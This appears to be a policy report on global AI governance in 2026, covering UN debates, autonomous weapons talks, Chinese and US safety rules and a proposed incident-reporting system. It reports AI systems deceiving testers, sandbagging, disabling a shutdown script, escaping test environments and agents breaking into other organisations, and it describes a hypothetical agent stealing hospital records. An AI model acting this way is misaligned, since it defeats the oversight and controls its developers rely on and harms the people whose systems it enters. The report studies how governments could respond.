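BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reported that Altman also told the Council that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions. The US government was not persuaded, and Kratsios said that rapid progress was no reason to pause and that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

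Fu called for solidarity and for giving development and security equal weight. His statement favoured shared governance, but in Xinhua's account it had none of the detail in the executives' proposals. Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that humans must control AI but said each state should set its own controls. He wanted any international dialogue to be intergovernmental and based on consensus. Russia therefore shared China's preference for governments over companies and America's preference for national rules.

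The session ended without any reported resolution or statement by the Council. France had convened it as a briefing, which needs no agreed text, and the American and Russian positions would have made one hard to get. The meeting's main effect was to bring loss of control before the UN body responsible for peace, and later presidencies can return to the subject.

### Votes on autonomous weapons and military AI

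The General Assembly's First Committee deals with disarmament, and no state has a veto there, so its votes are the clearest record of states' positions. Austria has led the resolutions on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. The Netherlands and South Korea have led those on military AI more broadly, including software for intelligence, logistics and planning.

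| Committee vote | For | Against | Abstained | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | For | Abstained | Against |
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | For | Abstained | Against |
| Military AI, 2024 | 165 | 2 | 6 | For | For | Against |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against | Abstained | Against |

Most states' positions have hardly changed in three years. The main exception is the United States, which voted for these resolutions under Biden and votes against them under Trump, including the 2025 successor to the military AI resolution. The resolutions asked the Secretary-General for reports, arranged consultations and urged faster work in the CCW. They did not restrict any weapon, so the United States and Russia were voting against more discussion.

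The Committee also approved a text in 2025 on the risks of putting AI into the command systems of nuclear weapons. It passed by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia opposed it.

The military AI resolutions led to informal exchanges at the UN in June 2026. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said there that military AI was an irreversible trend and that all relevant weapons should remain under human control at all times, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). He wanted the UN to play an "appropriate role", whereas Chinese diplomats ask for it to be the "main channel" for civilian AI. China therefore seems less eager for UN authority when its own armed forces are involved.

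### How the weapons talks missed their deadline

The CCW is a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its parties have held formal expert talks on autonomous weapons since 2017. In 2023 they told the experts to draft the elements of an "instrument" in time for the treaty's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026. Guterres and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

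The expert group finished in September with a weakened report. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) had described American and Russian resistance as the group's last session closed. The Review Conference opened on 16 November with most states still in favour of negotiating a protocol. Russia held up the agenda on the first day in a dispute over observers' rights, and later kept observers out, including the European Union. The chair got around this by continuing the talks informally.

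Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the wording through the week:

1. The text that most states backed would have had them negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen wanted to finish within a year.
2. By Thursday evening every important word had a rival in square brackets, such as "consider and formulate" for "negotiate" and "instrument" for "protocol".
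3. On Friday night the majority gave up the requirement that the result be a protocol and accepted an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".
4. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the draft said states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
5. By 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

States adopted that last version before dawn on 21 November. The experts will report back in 2028 (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). The outcome could be a treaty, voluntary guidelines or nothing, and any of the 128 parties can still block an agreement.

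Accounts differ on who was to blame. Løvold holds Russia and the United States jointly responsible. Diplomats quoted by the Guardian accused Russia of filibustering but thought the American delegates wanted a text everyone could accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The two views are compatible, because the United States had proposed five more years of talks on voluntary guidelines and, with Russia blocking anything stronger, did not need to obstruct the talks itself. Britain, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules, so Russia's obstruction spared several American allies from having to object in public.

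Bot Mutiny's summary lists China among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one. This position made Beijing look more cooperative than Washington. China gave up nothing by taking it, because Russia's opposition meant that nobody tested how far China would go.

The majority could now negotiate a treaty outside the CCW. Campaigners count 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). Governments that could not get a ban on landmines through the CCW negotiated one outside it in 1997, and they did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way might stigmatise them, but it would not bind the armies most likely to use them at scale.

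### What China would ban

China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and in 2022 it began to divide them into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" systems. Under its working papers, an unacceptable weapon has five characteristics:

- It is lethal.
- It operates without human intervention or control throughout its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
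- It learns from its surroundings and can expand its functions beyond what humans expect.

A weapon must have all five to fall under the ban, so the category is very small. A drone that searches an area, picks out vehicles and attacks them without human approval is not "unacceptable" if its operator can recall it or if its software stays fixed during the mission. The ICRC's definition covers any weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention, so the same drone would count as autonomous and need strict limits.

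The fourth characteristic narrows the ban further. Humanitarian law already forbids weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, so China is largely offering to outlaw weapons that are illegal now. Few armies would want them, because a machine that its owner cannot stop also endangers the owner.

China's conditions for acceptable systems are that they follow humanitarian law and that humans can suspend them at any time. Shen's demand for human control "at all times" could rule out the drone in the example if control means approving each attack, but it would allow the drone if control means being able to stop it. Under the second reading, China could support a protocol without giving up any weapon it is likely to be building.

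### Summits on responsible military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea also started a separate series of summits on military AI, known as REAIM. The great powers have gradually stopped endorsing the summits' declarations.

| Summit | Endorsements | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 countries | Endorsed | Endorsed | Not invited |
| Seoul, September 2024 | 61 countries | Endorsed | Declined | Absent |
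| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 present | Declined | Declined | Did not endorse |

The Hague text was a general call for responsible use. The Seoul text was more practical and covered risk assessments, human control and keeping AI from helping to spread weapons of mass destruction. China refused to sign the Seoul text just before voting for the broader General Assembly resolution on military AI, so it may have objected more to the forum than to the subject. A summit run by two American allies gives Beijing less influence than a UN process does.

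The United States also launched its own declaration on the military use of AI in 2023. More than 50 states have joined, but China and Russia have not. Under the declaration, armed forces should test their AI systems and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways, but each government judges its own compliance.

### The UN mechanism on information security

AI that can break into computers comes under another UN process, the Global Mechanism on information and communications technologies. This permanent successor to a series of temporary working groups held its first meeting in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. All UN members may take part, and they decide by consensus.

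Russia brought information security to the UN in 1998. Russia and China have long wanted new binding rules for states, while the United States and its allies argue that existing international law and the voluntary norms agreed in 2015 are enough. China presented its position paper on digital sovereignty at the July meeting. In it, according to Tao and Sun, China also asks states to prevent a cyber arms race and not to damage one another's critical infrastructure. The second request largely repeats one of the 2015 norms, which Russia, China and the United States all accepted and have each accused others of breaking.

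The Mechanism deals with what states do to each other, but no government ordered the attack on Hugging Face. Norms about state conduct could still apply if a government knowingly let such attacks continue from its territory, but they offer little guidance on how a developer should contain its agents. The civilian bodies can discuss containment but have no mandate on conflict between states. Each mandate would cover only part of an autonomous attack by a privately owned model on another country's hospitals.

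### The direct channel in 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI. The only formal round of talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. White House and State Department officials led the American side, and the head of the foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese side. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for a second round.

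Six months later, at a summit in Lima on 16 November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, so only China's commitment was new. Russia has made no equivalent pledge.

The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI system could still analyze satellite data, report that missiles were on their way and recommend a response to a president with ten minutes to decide. The statement also has no means of verification. It was nonetheless the first time the two governments had agreed on any limit to military AI, and both could accept it easily because neither wanted a machine to launch its missiles.

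### The AI Dialogue of 2026

The Trump administration revived the channel through trade officials. In mid-September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" (Curi and Caputo, *Scoop*, 2026). Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng that weekend, a few days before a planned summit between the two countries' presidents (CNA, *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, 2026). China's commerce ministry later called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). It was the eighth round of those consultations, and tariffs were also on the agenda.

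Trump and Xi then agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

In a November speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, Bessent said the two sides had begun work on a new round of talks, according to Sputnik's Chinese service. He said the Dialogue should protect both countries from AI's risks and prevent misunderstandings, and that direct channels would let either country promptly warn the other of a serious AI incident. He gave no date for another session, so September's talks remain the only confirmed meeting of the Dialogue itself.

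The presidents met again in Shenzhen that month, around the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit. Trump spoke against global rules for AI, and Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*). On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and he counted this among the trip's main achievements (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

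This understanding is broader and vaguer than the Lima statement. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike, or only that someone switched the system on. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. The wording comes from an interview with an American minister, not from a joint text.

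Attaching AI to the trade talks helps because Bessent and He meet often and can reach their presidents quickly, whereas the officials who met in Geneva in 2024 never met again in that format. But a tariff dispute could interrupt warnings about AI incidents, and either side could try to trade safety cooperation for access to chips or minerals. A finance minister also cannot commit the Pentagon or the People's Liberation Army to much unless their own officers join the talks.

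### Whether two-power talks weaken the UN

At a press conference in September, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether the Dialogue, which looked closer to the American model, meant that China had changed its position. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, repeated that the UN should be the main channel and said China was also willing to talk with Washington, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). These positions are compatible, but Beijing now handles what may be the most urgent questions in talks with only the United States.

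The incident channel, as Bessent describes it, would carry warnings between Washington and Beijing, which gives other countries reason to worry. Australia, whose health statistics an American company's agent had accessed, would learn nothing from the channel unless one of the two governments chose to pass the information on. Governments can also use bilateral promises as an excuse to avoid binding agreements. During the Geneva conference, the United States pointed out that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that same week, and it still would not accept a binding treaty.

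The history of arms control supports a more hopeful view. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Other governments obtained changes, including a commitment to negotiate on disarmament, and the General Assembly endorsed the result in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4. The treaty depended on agreement between the two powers, but they needed other states to join to make it universal.

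So far the AI talks have not followed that path. A year after Biden and Xi made their nuclear statement, the United States voted against the First Committee's text on AI in nuclear command systems. The change of president partly explains the vote, but the vote also shows how little a bilateral statement binds a successor when it is not part of a wider agreement. The Shenzhen understanding did not prevent a UN treaty either, since Russia would have blocked negotiations in Geneva whatever Trump and Xi had said.

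Incident reporting is the issue most likely to connect the US-China channel with the UN talks. Before either government can warn the other of a "serious" AI incident, the two have to agree on what counts as one, and Bengio asked the Security Council for this definition. If Washington and Beijing published theirs, other governments could adopt it at the second Global Dialogue in May 2027 without creating a regulator, which the United States says it wants to avoid.

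## What the contest does to norms on AI safety and security

Incident reporting is one of six safety norms that keep coming up in the texts governments have negotiated since 2023:

- Testing before release means that someone checks a model for dangerous abilities before outsiders can use it.
- Incident reporting means telling an authority when an AI system has caused serious harm or come close to it.
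- Human control means that people can override a system and switch it off.
- Limits on dangerous capabilities are promises not to build or release a model that can do certain things, such as help make a biological weapon, without adequate safeguards.
- Protection against misuse covers safeguards in the model and laws against the people who abuse it.
- Respect for rights means that AI does not discriminate, enable unlawful surveillance or remove people's means of appeal.

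Almost any government will endorse these norms in a speech, but far fewer have turned them into law.

### What the texts require

The main US federal text is Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), which Trump signed on 2 June. China's fullest statement is *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. The EU column below is based mainly on the AI Act, and the UN column on the General Assembly's 2024 resolutions, which bind no state. "Binding" means that companies or officials have a legal duty.

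| Norm | United States | China | European Union | United Nations | Common ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Voluntary: up to 30 days' government access to models with advanced hacking ability | Binding: security assessment of public services, mainly of content. Guidance: testing throughout a system's life | Binding: evaluation of the most capable general-purpose models | Encourages testing before use | Models need testing, but for different things |
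| Incident reporting | Voluntary: a clearinghouse for software flaws | Binding: cybersecurity incidents. Guidance: a scale for AI incidents | Binding: serious incidents involving the most capable models | Encourages ways for users and outsiders to report incidents | The principle, without a shared definition |
| Human control | Not in the order; a Pentagon directive covers autonomous weapons | Guidance: AI must always remain under human control | Binding from December 2027: human oversight of high-risk systems | Encourages human oversight | The principle |
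| Limits on dangerous capabilities | No limit; a classified threshold decides which models the order covers | Guidance: study shared rules on catastrophic risk | Binding: assess and reduce severe risks, with no fixed ceiling | None | None |
| Protection against misuse | Binding: criminal law on hacking and fraud | Binding: providers must stop illegal content. Guidance: defences against AI cyberattacks | Binding: bans on some manipulative uses | Encourages safeguards | Broad agreement on crime and terrorism |
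| Respect for rights | Not in the order; general law applies | Binding: rules on personal data and discrimination, with few limits on the state | Binding: bans on social scoring and some biometric surveillance | States should stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law | The wording, but not limits on governments |

Governments agree most readily about crime and terrorism, because all of them feel threatened and none has to change its own conduct. They agree least about dangerous capabilities, and no text in the table prohibits a specific one.

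American developers have some legal duties because California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, as the law firm Pillsbury notes. California's law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. But a state government cannot negotiate an international reporting system, so the gap in federal law matters more internationally than domestically.

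### How seriously China takes loss of control

TC260 published the framework on 14 September 2026, ten days before Xi Jinping's talks with Trump at the White House. According to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), research institutes and companies helped write it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. It is the third version in three years. The 2025 version already covered loss of control, but the new one treats agents and robots as separate categories of risk, and its longest appendix is about managing agents.

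TC260's experts write that models may acquire permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive the people testing them and hide their real abilities. They describe models that disabled a shutdown script, deliberately did worse after recognising a test, and broke out of a test environment into real systems to improve their scores. The last case closely resembles the attack on Hugging Face, though TC260 names no company. In the preface, the experts also warn that AI has begun to improve itself, and ask whether its speed and direction could go beyond what humans can foresee and control.

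They also acknowledge the risks of open models, even though these are the most popular part of what China offers abroad. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, and its developer cannot fix every copy. TC260 also criticises closed models because outsiders have trouble auditing their safety rules.

TC260's remedies are weaker than its warnings. It calls innovation the "first priority" and, on catastrophic risk, commits only to studying guidelines that others could agree on. Its list of safety risks includes export controls by "individual countries", a trade grievance, alongside data theft and deceptive models. It also names WAICO as a platform for international cooperation on AI safety, although WAICO's published work plan includes no testing or incident reporting.

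Companies do not have to follow the framework. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar quoted in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), called it guidance that regulators can still use as a yardstick. An expert in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) described a system that combines self-assessment by companies, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration, admitted that China still lacks regular professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' guardrails.

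China's binding rules address dangers other than loss of control. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) lists content rules, algorithm filings, security assessments and labels on synthetic media. A 2024 TC260 standard for the security assessment lists 31 risks, such as discrimination, breaches of privacy and content that violates "core socialist values", but does not include loss of control. China revised its Cybersecurity Law in 2025 to mention AI, but the change created no new duties for developers, according to AI Safety in China, a specialist newsletter.

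SCSP, an American think tank that favours competing hard with China, argues that the main Chinese debate over AI is between control and speed. Officials want AI to spread quickly without weakening the Communist Party's hold on information. SCSP's best evidence is a September essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who listed political security first among AI's risks and warned that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could cause unrest. The government also wants more than 90 per cent adoption of AI agents and new smart devices by 2030. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so a promise of "safe" AI can mean a model that obeys its operators or one that does not embarrass the state.

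Chinese companies have begun to act on some severe risks. In August 2026 Z.ai (Zhipu) delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had previously justified such a delay publicly on safety grounds (eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). Two weeks is enough time to warn defenders, but the delay does little to control how people use the weights after release, as Z.ai acknowledged.

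Companies pay less attention to loss of control than to misuse. SCSP writes that DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks but does not publish the results. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in May that, across the models it monitors, safeguards against misuse were improving while those against loss of control had stagnated. Chinese experts and standards officials appear to take loss of control seriously, but the regulators' compulsory checks and most companies' public practice do not yet reflect their concern.

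### Executive Order 14409

The American order is much narrower than the Chinese framework, but it gives agencies with real technical capacity a job to do. It told them to complete two tasks within 60 days. One was a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, under which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The other was a voluntary arrangement with developers:

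1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building is likely to be covered.
2. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days.
3. The two sides choose trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early and can repair their systems before attackers have it.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public could wait longer. The order does not require developers to take part or to fix what officials find, and it rules out using this arrangement to create compulsory licences. Tanner and colleagues note that the order gives no purpose for the access beyond identifying covered models, and that the NSA, the Treasury and the cybersecurity agency lead while NIST has only a consultative role.

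Biological weapons, deception and loss of control do not appear in the order. A model that is very good at avoiding human oversight could therefore fall outside the process because its hacking ability is mediocre.

Observers dispute how voluntary the arrangement is in practice. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the order voluntary in form but stresses the institutions it builds. German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* puts "voluntary" in quotation marks. The government also has compulsory powers outside the order. SCMP reported that one such measure, an export control directive, led Anthropic to suspend its two most advanced models that June. After seeing this, other developers might prefer to cooperate early. Shortly after the suspension, Z.ai announced the full release of its open model GLM-5.2, which gave users who had lost an American model a Chinese alternative.

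The US and Chinese governments have built their strongest checks on AI around the dangers they fear most, which are hacking for the US and political content for China. Only the EU legally requires developers to assess a broad range of severe risks, including loss of control, but it has few frontier developers of its own.

### Whether sponsors trade safety for votes

Roberto Viola of the European Commission came closest to arguing that competition dilutes safety when he warned the Global Dialogue in Geneva against a race to the bottom. The full argument is that a sponsor needs the votes of developing countries, whose governments mostly want capacity-building, so it offers them training and investment and drops any clause on testing that might put them off.

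China's 2024 resolution omitted the American call for testing, and neither Washington's AI Opportunity statement nor the New Delhi declaration deals with dangerous capabilities.

There is little sign that safety clauses lose votes. The American resolution attracted 123 co-sponsors with its testing clause intact, and Brazil, India and Nigeria accepted the Bletchley Park warning about catastrophic harm. A change of president explains the American shift better than bargaining with poorer countries does. China asked leading companies for guardrails in Shanghai in July 2026, while it was courting developing countries there.

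Drafting records could supply the evidence the argument lacks if they showed a sponsor deleting a testing clause because developing countries objected. The argument would be hard to maintain if governments wrote testing or incident reporting into the "common understandings" of 2027 and kept the Group of 77's support. So far, the search for broad support seems to produce texts that require little of their signatories on either aid or safety.

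### Whether rivalry spreads safety norms

The opposite argument is that rivals adopt safety norms to look responsible. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, sees American and Chinese developers converging in their concern about safety, and cites public remarks by DeepSeek's chief executive and a co-founder of Z.ai. It does not attribute this to rivalry, but other Chinese experts suggest a motive. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that some of them ask why the United States leads the conversation on AI safety when it lacks even a basic federal framework, a point China can press only if it has a safety programme of its own.

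China's conduct gives the argument some support. China copied the American definition of trustworthy AI in 2024 and has updated its framework every year since. Z.ai's staged release came after American companies had restricted models that were good at hacking.

Sceptics answer that a government can adopt vocabulary without changing its behaviour. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, predicts that Beijing will not negotiate on AI safety in good faith and recommends maximum pressure through export controls. But Washington, like Beijing, has rejected a proposed safety measure. When American executives called in September for slower frontier development, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and Trump denounced efforts to constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy", according to SCSP.

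Accidents may also explain the progress better than rivalry does. According to the German Marshall Fund, over the summer OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and OpenAI itself, Anthropic found that its models had compromised three other organisations, and evaluators caught Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K3 acting outside the limits of their tests. A company whose agent has escaped has good reason to improve its containment even if no foreign government is watching.

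The timing of future measures can help distinguish the two explanations. If companies and regulators tighten their practices before summits or foreign sales, and keep them tight afterwards, rivalry is probably part of the reason. If they act only after accidents, or abandon staged releases once a competitor moves faster, it is not. The evidence shows that safety language, and perhaps some safeguards against hacking, spread between rivals, but it does not yet show this for precautions against loss of control.

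### Whether forums matter when so few control frontier AI

AI Safety in China reported in May that some Chinese experts think only China and the United States have the capacity, resources and convening power to bring about an effective global framework. The Scientific Panel's figures on computing power and model development support this view. Neither Z.ai's delay nor Anthropic's suspension depended on a decision by any international forum.

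This argument is stronger than the other two, but it proves less than its advocates want. The EU has little frontier AI, yet its law obliges any company that sells a highly capable model there to evaluate it and report serious incidents. These rules have begun to spread beyond the EU. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), from an American organisation that evaluates models, turns the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice into a template that any developer may copy. But the EU has this influence because its market is large, and most countries in the UN's forums have no comparable market.

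Open weights weaken the argument further. Once Z.ai has published a model's weights, neither the Chinese nor the US government decides who runs it or whether they leave its safeguards in place. Control passes to thousands of users and to the governments that police them, which meet at the UN.

Forums can also supply definitions that the two powers later use. One clear case of a frontier developer or either government changing a decision because of a forum's text would refute the sceptics' claim that the forums hardly matter. The closest candidate is the International AI Safety Report, whose risk categories also appear in Chinese AI governance, but nobody has shown that they came from the report. If both governments are still ignoring common definitions after 2027, the sceptics will have been right, at least on frontier risks.

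### A shared system for reporting serious incidents

Suppose an agent running on a commercial model escapes a test, enters a hospital's computers in a third country and copies patient records. The hospital sees strange traffic but does not know its source, while the developer sees that its agent escaped but may not know what it reached. Each has only part of the information that other hospitals need to protect themselves.

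A short first notice could cover who developed and ran the system, what it did and when, which computers it reached, and whether anyone has stopped it. A report on the cause could follow once companies have repaired the flaw. Existing deadlines vary widely. China gives most network operators four hours to report a significant cybersecurity incident. The EU's code of practice allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, and California normally allows 15 days.

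| Party | What it would have to disclose | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Break-ins by American companies' agents, and the model involved | Details could expose companies to lawsuits or hint at what the NSA's classified tests measure |
| China | The same for Chinese companies and state-backed laboratories | Officials treat many security failures as political secrets |
| European Union | Reports that its AI Office receives, many about American models | It owes companies confidentiality |
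| Other states | Attacks on their own systems and the traces left behind | They would reveal weak defences, and many lack staff who can recognise an AI attack |

#### Where it could sit

The new channel between Washington and Beijing would be the fastest host, but it excludes the government of the hospital's country. Its scope is also unclear. SCSP quotes the White House as calling it a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for super intelligence. If that name is taken literally, the channel would not cover any system in use today.

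The OECD already has categories for AI incidents, but China is not a member. The United States has not joined WAICO. The Global Dialogue includes everyone, but it meets for only two days a year and has no technical staff. Some Chinese proposals still favour the UN. The World Internet Conference, which China hosts, proposed a UN-centred framework for frontier risks in a November 2025 report, according to AI Safety in China. An analyst quoted by Zhang suggested a UN vulnerability-reporting system with technical help from both China and the West.

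The ITU looks like the most practical choice for a common form and a registry. The United States and China both belong to it, companies can take part, and it has permanent staff under an American head. Washington might still refuse to give the work to a UN agency, and would worry about Chinese editors writing the format. A network of national computer emergency teams could exchange the reports instead, but export controls can disrupt such a network. The main global association of these teams suspended Huawei in 2019 because of American export rules.

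#### How anyone could check

States agreed to something similar for nuclear accidents in 1986, five months after the explosion at Chernobyl. The Soviet Union, the United States and China joined a convention that requires governments to notify others of civilian accidents that could spread radiation across borders. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary. Hiding a nuclear accident is risky because other countries can detect the radiation, as Sweden did in 1986. An AI agent, by contrast, may leave no trace that points to its developer.

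The best substitute is to collect reports from both victims and developers. If a hospital reports a break-in and its logs match a model whose developer reported nothing, the registry's staff have a reason to question the developer. Investigators from rival countries can help each other. Axios reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to investigate the OpenAI breach after guardrails stopped American models from helping. Developers of open-weight models often cannot see what happened, so whoever ran the system would have to report it.

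Matching reports would still miss incidents that stay inside a laboratory. Finding those requires access to company records, protection for employees who report them and officials who can interpret the evidence. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that US-China talks could otherwise produce "a channel rather than a process".

#### Where agreement would probably fail

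Negotiators could probably agree to cover attacks on critical infrastructure. The chair's statement from Shanghai, which Jiemian published, lists finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport as sectors that frontier AI could threaten, and the American order lists hospitals, banks and utilities. Four other questions would be much harder to agree on.

- **Political content.** After Chen's essay, China might want to report a fake video of a leader as a serious incident. Democracies would fear that a safety registry was helping a government to trace its critics.
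- **Unrepaired flaws.** A report that describes a software flaw also tells readers how to use it. Chinese rules already require companies to tell the government about flaws in their products within 48 hours, and American intelligence agencies keep some flaws secret for their own operations.
- **Military systems.** Neither power is likely to report what its armed forces' models do, so a state could label an embarrassing incident military and keep quiet.
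- **Near misses.** An agent that deceives its testers and gets no further may be the most valuable warning of all. It is also the event a company can most easily hide, and a rival could learn from the report how capable the model is.

A system that covered only civilian attacks across borders, and withheld technical details until a fix existed, would avoid most of these disputes. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, so the system would have covered the attack on Hugging Face only if negotiators counted a company with users around the world as a cross-border victim.
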